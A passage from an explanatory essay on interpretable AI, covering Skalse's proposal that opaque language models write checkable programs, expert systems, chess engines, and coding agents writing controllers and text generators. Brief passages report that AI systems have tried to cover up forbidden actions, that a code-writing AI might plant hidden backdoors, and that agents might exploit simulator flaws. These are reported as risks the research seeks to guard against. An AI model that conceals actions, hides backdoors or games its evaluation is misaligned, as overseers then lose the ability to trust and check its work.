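- at least five seeds at each of several sizes, with one larger size held back to test predictions that the researchers recorded in advance
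- several measures of readability, including a check that each explanation is faithful to the full model
- people who did not build the models, randomly assigned to a model and scored on how well they predict its behaviour or find a planted fault
- models that have been through reinforcement learning, with faults more complicated than a single trigger word
- the total compute used, including failed runs and tuning.

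Five seeds, four sizes and three designs require 60 training runs before any tuning. That many runs is not feasible for a sparse model at GPT-3's level, but it may be for models as small as Korznikov and colleagues'. Their 35 runs could have covered seven combinations of width and sparsity with five seeds each. Reinforcement learning and complicated faults are harder to include because the model must be capable enough to learn them.

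## The proposal to have AI write interpretable programs

A programmer can change one rule in an explicit program and rerun the tests, without the costly training runs that make new network designs hard to study. The main obstacle has been the labour of writing the rules, and AI systems that write code could remove it.

### Why hand-built systems fell behind

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, and a separate program works out which rules apply to a case. These systems appeared in the 1970s and spread through industry in the 1980s. One of the most successful, XCON, chose the components for customers' orders of Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in 1978, and it eventually had about 2,500 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25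 million a year.

Getting the rules was slow because engineers had to interview specialists, turn their answers into rules and test the rules on real cases. XCON's experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration. MYCIN took five or six years to develop and covered only a small part of medicine, mainly severe bacterial infections. Specialists also know things they cannot put into words. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to state a rule that would pick out the same pixels.

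The rules were also hard to maintain, because a new one could change the effect of an old one. With 2,500 rules, over 3 million pairs might interact. The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1, an Australian medical system, kept a database of past cases to check whether a correction had broken something else. Their experience led to ripple-down rules, which attach each correction to the rule that failed, as an exception that applies only there.

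Developers of a learned system do not need to interview specialists. They collect examples, and training picks up regularities that nobody could have stated. They can then improve the system with more data and computing power instead of more of the specialists' time, but they no longer have rules to read.

### Skalse's proposal

The AI researcher Joar Skalse wants to keep the readable rules and hand the labour to a machine. Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, lists three existing ways to trust an AI system's answer: check the answer, examine the model, or rely on the process that trained it. He adds another:

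1. An opaque model, such as a large language model, writes a readable program.
2. People check the program, perhaps with the help of tools.
3. The program gives the answers, and the model plays no further part.

Skalse compares this to a mathematical proof. A proof can come from a dishonest or incompetent mathematician and still establish the theorem, because other people can check every step. To judge a chess move, by contrast, people must either trust the player or be good at chess themselves. If a model writes a chess program instead of suggesting a move, people can check the program once and then rely on all its moves.

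Skalse's other example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and then try to trick it into doing so, but they cannot try every possible prompt. He would have the language model write an expert system instead. If this system can recommend only treatments from a list of 400, none of them homeopathic, anyone who reads the code can confirm that no input will make it recommend homeopathy.

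This would not show that the system recommends the right treatment for each patient. A proof must establish an exact statement, and nobody has one for what makes medical advice good. The comparison therefore works best for narrow properties that people can state exactly.

### An argument from full interpretability

Skalse does not know whether a readable program could do the job of a chief executive. He argues that if it couldn't, post-hoc interpretability would run into the same limit:

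1. Suppose that a neural network can do a task and that people can fully interpret it, which means understanding every step that affects its output.
2. People who understand every step can write the steps down as a program.
3. This program does the task as well as the network does, because it follows the same steps, and it is readable, because people already understand them.
4. Therefore, if people can fully interpret a network that does the task, a readable program for the task exists.
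5. Equivalently, if no readable program for the task exists, nobody can fully interpret a network that does it.

The argument seems sound, but it applies only to full interpretation. Investigators can find out why a model inserted a security hole without understanding the rest of it. Post-hoc tools could therefore still be useful for a task that no readable program can do.

A task may also have a readable program even when the network that does it is very hard to interpret. Skalse stresses that the program can work completely differently from any network. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, but a programmer can do it with one line of code.

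A commenter on Skalse's post used this freedom to compare explaining a given network with producing and explaining any program that performs about as well. The second task cannot be harder than the first, because someone who had explained the network could submit the network itself as the program. It remains uncertain how much easier it is to write a new program.

### Finding the program

A readable program for a difficult task could exist and still be too hard to find. Factoring large numbers can be hard in the same way. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, anyone given the primes can check them in an instant, but no published method can find them in a reasonable time.

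Skalse's argument yields a program only for someone who has already interpreted the network. Anyone else has to search for one, and an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. A language model can find useful programs among them only because it has learned from existing code and can test its attempts.

In simple cases, researchers have extracted the program from a trained network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting small transformers as short programs in RASP, a language designed to mirror how transformers compute. The transformers had learned simple algorithmic tasks and could handle longer inputs than those in their training data.

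Chess is a harder test. The engine Stockfish used to score positions with a readable formula based on chess concepts. Experts wrote the formula, and the project tuned it by having versions of the engine play each other. In August 2020, the developers added a neural network as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was already more than 80 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength. The developers deleted the formula from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. By then the formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*. A player rated 250 points higher should win about 81% of the points in a match.

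Capable people with fast, objective feedback failed to find a readable formula that matched the network, though this doesn't prove that none exists. AI systems could try far more formulas than those people did, but feedback on many other tasks, such as running a company, is much slower and less clear.

### Objections and replies

#### Intelligence may be too messy

One commenter suspected that intelligence is too detailed and messy for people to understand except in broad outline. All known examples of it come from brains and large trained networks, and none from expert systems. Skalse replied that this is probably true to some extent, but that it would also rule out fully interpreting networks. His reply implies that the objection applies equally to his proposal and to full interpretation, but it doesn't show that either can succeed.

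A theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, supports part of the objection. It shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, so a very general predictor cannot be short. It might still be readable, like a long encyclopedia made up of clear articles.

The commenter who compared explaining a network with replacing it raised the related problem that a strong chess program might have to reward some odd-looking feature of a position just because positions with that feature tend to be won. Skalse thinks such rules are acceptable if people can understand what they do. People often give each other this kind of advice, such as to solve a maze by starting from the end. The commenter largely agreed, and suggested that for AI safety it may be enough to see that a rule does nothing dangerous.

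#### The author would need to be a general AI

Another objection is that only a general AI could write the program for a general AI, especially since no such program exists to learn from. Skalse agrees, but he wants to make powerful AI trustworthy, not to avoid building it.

A powerful, opaque AI that writes these programs might itself be unsafe. Skalse argues that in theory nobody needs to know whether it is safe, just as nobody needs to trust the mathematician. He concedes that in practice developers would have to get the AI to write the code without hiding backdoors they cannot detect. He expects this to be much easier than aligning an independent agent, because writing software is a short-term task that does not require lasting goals.

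The AI systems that would write these programs were easier to trust in 2023 than they are now. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes coding agents as routinely completing software tasks that take several hours. Some AI systems have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. As developers become less able to rely on the AI, the proposal depends more on how well they can check the programs it writes.

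#### Piles of rules may be brittle

A third commenter asked for a difficult task on which an expert system would be more robust than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on examples from GPT-4, and doubted that there was one. In a program that decides whether a review is favourable, for example, a rule that "good" is a positive word needs an exception for "not good", which needs its own exception for "not only good but cheap". The commenter pointed out that a transparent program lets people understand its failures but does not prevent them.

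Skalse had no example to offer. He thinks the main problem with symbolic systems is the labour they require, not their performance. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years to build, and he guesses that someone could now get similar results in an afternoon by fine-tuning GPT-2. But many language models working together might do 1,000 years of programming in a weekend. He would also accept a moderate loss of performance for transparency.

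Later experiments give both sides some support. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write hundreds of Python functions that each measure one feature of an input. A standard algorithm then combined the features using decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests. The best version scored 98.8 out of 100 at telling human writing from AI writing, compared with 99.0 for a specialised detector.

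However, two of its three most important features were the share of quotation marks that were curly and the share of the text in parentheses. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, and a writer who changed the quotation marks could probably mislead the program. In another experiment, a program had to tell land birds from water birds. It was right about every land bird photographed against land but only 84% of those against water. Neural networks make this mistake too, but here the researchers could find the cause by reading the descriptions of the features, which showed that the program was relying on vegetation.

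### Programs with some learned parts

Skalse expects that competitive programs will often need some parts that people cannot read. The chess commenter suggested a weaker version of Skalse's proposal, which is to write as much of the system as possible in explicit code and use learning only for the rest.

A typical chess engine has a move generator, which lists the legal moves, a search, which explores possible continuations, and an evaluation, which scores the positions at the end of the search. Suppose that White can play A or B, that Black has two replies to each, and that the evaluation adds up three features. Positive numbers favour White:

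| White's move | Black's reply | Material | King safety | Bishop pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B | B1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | B2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The search assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. A is therefore worth −1 and B +0.5, so the engine plays B. If it examines B first and then A2, it can reject A without examining A1, because A can no longer be better than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets engines search much further ahead.

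A reader can see from the table that the engine rejected A because reply A2 would win a pawn for White but expose White's king. If a neural network evaluated the positions, the reader would see only the last column. They would still know which reply ruled out A, but not why the resulting position was bad. If a network chose the move directly, they would see no reasons.

Explicit search does not seem to reduce playing strength. In the tournament reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a 270-million-parameter network that plays without search reached a rating of 2299. Stockfish 16, which searches, reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move and 2935 with more time. The two also evaluate positions differently, so search may not account for the whole gap. But Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero both combine search with a neural network, and *How Reasoning Evolves from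 Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3652 and 3444. Making the evaluation readable too does reduce strength, as Stockfish's old formula shows.

Explicit code can also guarantee some properties regardless of what the learned part does. The search considers only moves from the move generator, so if that code is correct, the engine cannot play an illegal move. In the medical example, a language model could turn a patient's words into a list of symptoms, and fixed rules could then choose the treatment. If the language model misread the patient, the system might recommend the wrong treatment, but it could only recommend treatments included in the rules.

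#### Letting a language model write the features

The commenter suggested making the evaluation more readable by having language models write about 1,000 Python functions that detect features of a position, such as whether White has both bishops. A neural network would combine their outputs, and it could presumably be smaller than one that had to learn everything from the raw board. Stockfish already does something similar on a small scale. Its developers strengthened the network in Stockfish 19 by adding inputs that describe pairs of pawns, though the network remains opaque.

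Poesia and Sampaio tested a closely related idea, with decision trees in place of the small network. The aim was to predict Stockfish's estimate of White's chance of winning. Their more successful method grows a tree by repeating three steps:

1. Find the branch of the tree that contributes most to the total error.
2. Show a language model the tests that lead to this branch and some of the positions that end up there, and ask it for new features.
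3. Split the branch using the feature and threshold that best separate those positions.

The features became more specialised as the tree grew. An early one used 6 lines of code to add up the value of each side's pieces. A later one used 51 lines to measure how close pawns were to promotion. It first scored each pawn as 1/(1 + steps to promotion), so a pawn two steps away counted for 1/3 and one five steps away for 1/6. It then adjusted the score for whether enemy pawns could stop that pawn.

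Finally, a standard algorithm trained 500 trees on up to 1,000 of these features. To choose a move, the program scored the position after each legal move and took the best:

| Model | Training positions | Error in predicted chance of winning | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees using the raw board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| Trees using features by GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
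| Trees using features by GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 500 million | not reported | 58.5% |

With features from GPT-5 mini, the trees did about as well as a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions. The transformer kept improving with more data, but the trees gained almost nothing beyond 200,000 positions. Poesia and Sampaio think one reason may be that every feature is computed directly from the board, while a deep network can build features out of other features. The two sets of trees also show that a small average error does not guarantee good moves.

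Each function is easy to read, but one chess model can contain up to 50,000 lines of these functions, in addition to its 500 trees. The program also looked only one move ahead, so the experiment does not show how well an engine with a deep search would play using these features. Coding agents have since written complete engines with both evaluation and search, and the best of those that Acher and Jézéquel tested reached an Elo rating of about 1900 to 2100.

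## Symbolic systems that coding agents have built

Researchers can use AI to produce a symbolic program by training a neural network and converting it into code that works as the network does, or by having a language model write the program directly. Conversion has so far worked only for small networks and simple tasks. Direct writing has progressed much further, mostly in games and control problems, where a score quickly shows whether a change to the program helped.

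### Converting a trained network into code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the conversion for recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state:

new state = f(old state, input)

output = g(new state)

Here f and g are small neural networks. The method, called MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks of many sizes on the task and keep the smallest one that makes no errors on test data.
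2. Simplify its weights with changes of variables that leave the outputs the same, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Find the distinct hidden states. On simple tasks they often form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, so MIPS can relabel them with bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a finite-state machine, which is a table giving the next state and the output for every state and input.
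4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python loop.

In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS read these as two bits, the output digit and the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the resulting program computes

output digit = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0

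new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

The system adds 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, by ordinary column addition, starting from the right. In the first column, 1 + 1 gives an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The next column has 1, 0 and the carry, which also give 0 and a carry of 1. The last column has only the carry, so the answer is 100, or 4.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as running sums over lists of 10 or 20 numbers. The team had left out every task that its networks could not learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 of those that MIPS solved. Today's models are far stronger, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. MIPS failed when noise put wrong numbers into the table, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of distinct states.

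Without the simplification step, a program for adding the last five numbers began with constants such as 198, −11 and 483 and mixed its variables together at every step. The simplified program stored the five numbers and added them up.

### Learning by editing code

Deep reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a game-playing system, adjusts a neural network's weights to make actions that led to rewards more likely. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026) describes an alternative called heuristic learning, in which a coding agent edits a program and no weights change. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. (This is a different Weng from the author of *Scaling Laws, Carefully*.)

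Codex produced a mediocre program when the only instruction was to write a strategy for the game Breakout. It did much better when it had to maintain a whole cycle of experiments:

1. Try out the controls and record what the game returns.
2. Write code that locates the important objects, and rules that choose an action.
3. Play full games, logging the scores and recording videos.
4. Look for the cause of each failure in the logs and replays, and change the rules.
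5. Simplify the code, rerun the earlier tests and keep the new version if the score has not fallen.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The program predicts where the ball will land. If the ball is 40 pixels above the paddle, falling 2 pixels per step and moving 3 pixels to the right, it will land 20 steps later and 60 pixels further right, unless it bounces off a side wall first. Codex then fixed one problem at a time:

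| Score | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 387 | Returned the ball reliably, but the ball fell into a loop that hit no more bricks |
| 507 | Shifted its aim after a long time without points, which broke the loop |
| 839 | Looked only three steps ahead for fast, low balls, because the paddle had been overshooting |
| 864 (the maximum) | Late in the game, reduced the shift as the ball came close, and corrected for a delay in the paddle's movement |

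This version read object positions from the game's memory. Codex then adapted it to find the objects by colour in the image, and the new version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play. That step count leaves out the steps Codex had already spent working out the rules.

#### Simulated robots and Doom

Ant is a robot with four legs and eight joints in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Codex began with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,292 on average, and tuning raised this to 3,162. Codex then added short-range planning, in which the program simulates dozens of small adjustments to the gait at every step and uses the best one. The final version averaged about 6,006 over five runs. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837.

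Jiayi Weng places both scores within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning. But the programs have an advantage in this comparison because, unlike a standard neural policy, they use a simulator while they act. A real robot would have only an approximate model of its own body and surroundings.

Codex also wrote a program for VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The program picks out enemies and supplies by colour and shape, and averaged 557 points over ten runs of a combat level. The post gives no baseline for this score. Early versions used the game's map and special rules for particular starting conditions, but the final version uses neither.

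#### Fifty-seven Atari games

A broader test used the 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use as a benchmark. Codex worked on each game six times without human help, three times from images and three times from the game's memory. The baselines were two implementations of PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the median over all the games, on a scale where 1 is human performance:

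| Method | After about 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written programs, using images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Written programs, using memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO | clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The written programs therefore improved faster at first, but PPO later overtook them. Counting only the best of six runs for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but this selection inflates the result. The median also doesn't show how much results varied between games. For example, PPO was much stronger on *Atlantis* and *Road Runner*, while the programs did relatively well on *Tennis* and *Skiing*.

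The count of game steps excludes the computing power that Codex used to read logs and write code. It also doesn't account for what GPT-5.4 had probably learned about these famous games from its training text, whereas PPO started with no knowledge of them. Codex wrote the experiment reports itself, though the code is public and others can rerun it.

Simple rules showed a limit in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must explore many rooms before scoring much. One run scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves, with almost no reaction to the game. Such a program is easy to read but would probably fail if anything in the game changed.

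Earlier work needed more human help. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong et al., 2025), a language model revised Python programs that played three Atari games. People wrote the starting code and hints for different score levels, and an existing tool supplied the position and speed of every object. The programs reached the maximum score of 21 in Pong. In Breakout they scored 353, compared with 443 for PPO and 302 for DQN, an older algorithm.

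### Controlling fluids

Game scores could partly reflect strategies in a language model's training data. Flow control is a less familiar problem, which involves steering a moving fluid with jets, heaters or moving surfaces, using limited measurements. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tested coding agents on 13 simulated flow control problems. The best controller the agents wrote beat the best of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms on eight problems, equalled it on two and lost on three.

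The agents had the same simulation budget as the algorithms they competed with, and simulations they stopped early counted toward it. They could not change the simulator, read its hidden variables or use neural networks. Garnier and colleagues warn that without such restrictions, an agent might exploit a flaw in the simulator instead of finding a real control strategy.

In one problem, a thin film of liquid runs down a surface and five jets have to flatten its waves. For each jet, the controller measures the flow just upstream and combines its average, slope, curvature and latest value into one number, σ, which describes the shape of the wave. Leaving out the limits on the jets' strength, it then computes

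target = −0.35 × 0.95ʲ × σ(11 steps ago) + 0.03

new setting = 0.16 × target + 0.84 × old setting

where j is the number of the jet. The delay of 11 steps allows for the time the wave takes to travel from the sensor to the jet. If σ was 1 eleven steps ago, jet 0 has a target of −0.32. If that jet was off, its setting moves to about −0.05, and it continues towards the target only if the waves keep calling for it. Nobody had told the agent to include a delay.

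The explicit form also makes it easy to see how a controller changes when the problem changes. When the researchers doubled the number of jets to ten, the agent kept the same formula but shortened the delay to 8 steps, lowered the 0.35 to 0.28 and adjusted two other constants. The new controller eventually beat the best reinforcement learning result for ten jets. Other controllers transferred less easily, including one for reducing drag on a cylinder, which did badly at a higher flow speed until the agent revised it.

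Results depended heavily on the agent. On seven of the problems, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged a normalised score of 1.13, compared with 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Codex cost only about $12 per problem. The ban on neural networks still allowed some learned numbers. For example, one of the cylinder controllers includes a learned list of weights for its sensors.

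### Writing policies from the environment's source code

A coding agent may need even less trial and error if it can read the code of the simulator its program will run in. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) gave Codex with GPT-6 Astra the source code of 16 tasks, which covers how the world changes and how points are awarded. Codex could test and revise its programs, but the finished programs received only the observations a neural policy would get. In a second condition, Codex had the task descriptions and the interface but not the source code.

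| Task | Standard reinforcement learning | Codex without source code | Codex with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, four maps (wins) | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Grid mazes, four tasks (successes) | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Lunar lander without wind (points) | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Two-legged walker (points) | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Two-legged walker, harder course (points) | −96 | −28 | −13 |

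The programs with source access beat the standard algorithm on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft map, where they won 85% of battles and the standard algorithm won 95%. But some of the baselines were weak. The standard algorithm for the mazes struggled with tasks that require memory, and DreamerV3, a more advanced algorithm, outperformed the programs on both walker tasks.

Codex often needed far less practice than reinforcement learning algorithms. It reached 80% success in a maze with a locked door after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. On one StarCraft map, Codex reached 80% wins after about 19,000 steps, compared with 1.6 million for the standard algorithm. The two-legged walker was much harder to program, and Codex needed about 530,000 steps to reach the target score, not far below PPO's 633,000.

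The rules can be very simple, as in one program that plays StarCraft. Its Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, retreat if an enemy Zealot, which fights at close range, comes within 2.8 units. For the first few steps after a Stalker fires, this distance rises to 5.7 units. Its own Zealots all rank enemy Stalkers by distance, health and shields, so they tend to attack the same target without communicating.

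#### How much the source code helped

Source access improved the average score on eight tasks, made no difference on five and lowered it slightly on three. These results could understate the value of source access, because the benchmarks are public and GPT-6 Astra may have seen their code in training.

Access to the source code mattered more when Codex had to work from a fixed set of recordings rather than try things out. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to complete four tasks, such as moving a kettle. For one set of recordings with few complete successes, the programs Codex wrote with the source code completed all four tasks in 92% of attempts, compared with 3% for those it wrote without it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had made progress but not which object it had put in the right place, and Codex could work this out from the source code.

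#### Where the programs failed

Codex did badly on precise physical control when it had only recordings. On nine tasks with simulated walking and running robots, its programs averaged 59.9 points, while the best reinforcement learning method averaged 80.6. On six tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17.4, half the score of a neural network trained only to imitate the recorded actions.

Small changes to a task could also break a program. When Zhang and colleagues cut the StarCraft units' sight range from 9 to 5, the program's win rate on one map fell from 85% to 4%. The standard algorithm, which they trained separately for each range, stayed at about 95%. A program for eight units against nine would not run with different numbers of units. After one revision, made without any testing, it won 94% of battles with ten against eleven, but only 14% with five against six and none with 27 against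 30.

Some of the programs built from recordings are also less symbolic than they look. For a simulated running robot, Codex used kernel ridge regression, which chooses an action by comparing the current state with recorded ones and combining the results with fitted weights. The code is short and explicit, but most of the behaviour comes from the data and weights, not from rules a person could read.

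### A coding agent against exhaustive search

Before language models could program, researchers often searched for programs by generating and testing every short one. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a coding agent on 14 small games, including chases, mazes and football. All the programs had to use the same small language, with commands such as "go to this object" and a function that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction.

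The researchers kept the search manageable with rules that exclude redundant expressions. For example, "if not A, do X, otherwise do Y" does the same thing as "if A, do Y, otherwise do X", so the rules exclude one of them.

They also combined the two methods. In the combined version, Codex with GPT-5.5 writes the outline of a program and leaves a gap, and the search tries every short expression that fits. Codex then uses the results to revise the outline or choose another gap. Each method had 20 minutes per game:

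| Method | Average score (search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Both combined | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse collects cheese that appears when it presses a button. The search found that the mouse should circle the button until the map is full of cheese and only then start collecting. Codex, the coding agent, missed this strategy. When the researchers showed it the better programs and asked why it had missed them, it usually answered that it had framed the task too narrowly and explored too little. A longer time limit might have helped, since Codex tested few programs.

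Exhaustive search also produced shorter programs than the coding agent did. Its largest expressions had 10 to 30 parts, depending on the game, while the agent's had 25 to 163. If the aim is code that people can check, it may be worth using a language model to write the outline and a search to fill in the details.

PPO had a higher average score than any of these methods, mainly because of two games. In one of them, the best strategy is to press a button as fast as possible, which the small language does not allow. The combined method beat PPO on ten of the 14 games, but Gumin and colleagues scored each program by its worst result over several runs, which may put PPO at a disadvantage because it learns to do well on average. The language also has only one numerical constant, so programs cannot fine-tune a distance or a delay as the fluid controllers do.

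### Programs that write text and store knowledge

Language tasks are harder to program because there are many ways to say the same thing. Developers have had some success where the content is already structured. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) used language models to write programs that turn database entries into sentences. For example, given the entries (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), a program could write "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland."

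Five components divide the work:

- A test engineer invents example inputs that cover every type of fact in the database.
- A software architect decides which functions the program needs.
- A software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- An evaluator runs the program and asks a language model whether each text matches its input.
- A code analyst examines the failures and sends the program back for repairs or a new design.

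The cycle ends when the program passes all the tests or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It uses no texts written by people as models. The finished programs average 168 lines of Python and run without a neural network. Six experts compared the output of the programs that GPT-4.1 wrote with that of two neural systems, using 100 inputs:

| System | Major invented facts | Minor errors, such as misspelt names | Missing facts | Awkward or ungrammatical text |
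|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained for the task | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
| Written programs | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Zero errors in 100 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. On the full test set, a language model judge flagged unsupported content in 2.9% of the programs' texts and 4.4% of Llama's. The same judge rated the programs' grammar well below Llama's on inputs with invented or swapped names. Some programs crashed on dates in an unfamiliar format, and none can express a type of fact that was not in its original database.

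How the agents organise the code affects whether anyone could maintain it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method in which a language model wrote and tested a separate rule for each training example. According to Lango and Dušek, that method produced more than 113,000 rules for data that their own method covers with 16 programs, one for each topic.

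Language models can also supply the knowledge for an expert system, which engineers once had to get by interviewing specialists. In 2025, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 to encode knowledge of a limited subject in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. The results were mostly accurate and coherent. Specialists still have to check the entries, and they can correct individual ones before anyone uses the system.

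### What these programs cannot yet do

None of these programs can hold an open-ended conversation, summarise an unfamiliar document or judge whether a business plan is wise. The programs from Zhang and colleagues come closest. They followed written instructions in a grid world with 99% success, but the instructions came from a small set of types, such as going to a red ball or putting one object next to another.

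One reason is that heuristic learning needs a quick and reliable measure of success, which such tasks lack. A language model could act as the judge, as it did for the text generator. But it would then be optimising the program for its own ratings, and it is much harder to check whether advice is good than whether a sentence matches two database entries.

Perception is the other large gap. Colour rules can find an enemy in Doom, but Jiayi Weng cannot imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. The controllers for games and fluids avoid this problem because their inputs are numbers, object positions or simple graphics. Neither these controllers nor the text generators call a neural network while running.

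Programs for messier inputs would probably have to call a neural network, as Stockfish does to evaluate chess positions. Jiayi Weng suggests that a robot could use small neural networks to recognise objects and explicit code for its rules and safety limits, while a language model revises the code between tasks. As in the earlier medical example, the code could guarantee how the robot responds to the networks' outputs, but not that those outputs are correct.

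## Reading and verifying machine-written programs

A program written by a coding agent helps with alignment only if people can find out what the program will do. Explicit rules make this easier but do not guarantee it, because readers can misunderstand a rule or lose track of how thousands of rules combine. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program has some properties without anyone reading the code, but only if people can state those properties exactly.

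### What the names in a program mean

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic systems seem interpretable largely because of their labels. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the diagram described how exercise affects sleep. Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, so a node called "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

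A short medical program shows how a label can mislead:

1. Set `allergic` to true if the patient's file lists an ibuprofen allergy. Otherwise, set it to false.
2. If the patient has a fever and `allergic` is true, recommend paracetamol.
3. If the patient has a fever and `allergic` is false, recommend ibuprofen.

| Patient with a fever | Patient's file | `allergic` | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
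| Allergic | Lists the allergy | true | Paracetamol |
| Allergic | Empty, because the patient is new | false | Ibuprofen |
| Not allergic | Lists an allergy by mistake | true | Paracetamol |

The variable `allergic` means only that the patient's file lists an allergy, so the program recommends ibuprofen for the new patient, whose allergy is missing from the file. A careful reader could notice this meaning in the first rule, but someone who read only the last two rules would think that the program never recommends ibuprofen for allergic patients. The code also doesn't show whether the files are accurate. The rules determine the output whatever the variables are called, so renaming `allergic` to `x7` would leave every recommendation unchanged.

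Commenters accepted much of Wentworth's argument but thought that his title went too far. One compared a neural network that needs N unlabelled parameters for a task with a probabilistic program that needs M. The program is obviously easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but people can interpret neither if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. Another reply was that a person's wrong label should be easier to correct than one from an opaque process. The response was that a fair comparison needs two systems that solve the same problem, and nobody can write a logic model by hand that does what deep learning does. A further comment was that such a model would differ from a neural network mostly in degree if it had to learn its structure from data.

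Programs from coding agents are an intermediate case missing from this debate. A language model has learned how people use words such as "allergic", so its variable names are usually informative, unlike the arbitrary units of a trained network. But the code may not do what the names suggest, and the programs can be very long, like Poesia and Sampaio's chess models.

### Logic programs learned from examples

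Inductive logic programming is an older way to get readable rules from data. The system receives some background knowledge, examples that the rules must imply and examples that they must not imply, and it searches for rules that fit. For instance, the background might state that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cleo. If Ann is a grandparent of Cleo and Bob is not, the system could learn this rule:

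X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y.

The learned programs are easy to correct, like other rule-based systems, and they have other advantages for safety. Developers choose which relations the rules may mention and how long the rules may be. They can also check whether a program has a property by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. For example, to check that a program never makes anyone their own grandparent, they can assume that it does. That person would then need a child who was also their parent, which is a contradiction if the background knowledge includes a rule that this is impossible.

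The main weakness of inductive logic programming is that its data must already be symbolic, which excludes raw images and sound. It has also fallen far behind neural networks on most tasks. Human values are as hard to write in logic as in any other code. Some systems invent new relations to shorten their programs, and then somebody has to work out what these relations mean.

### Testing explanations on people

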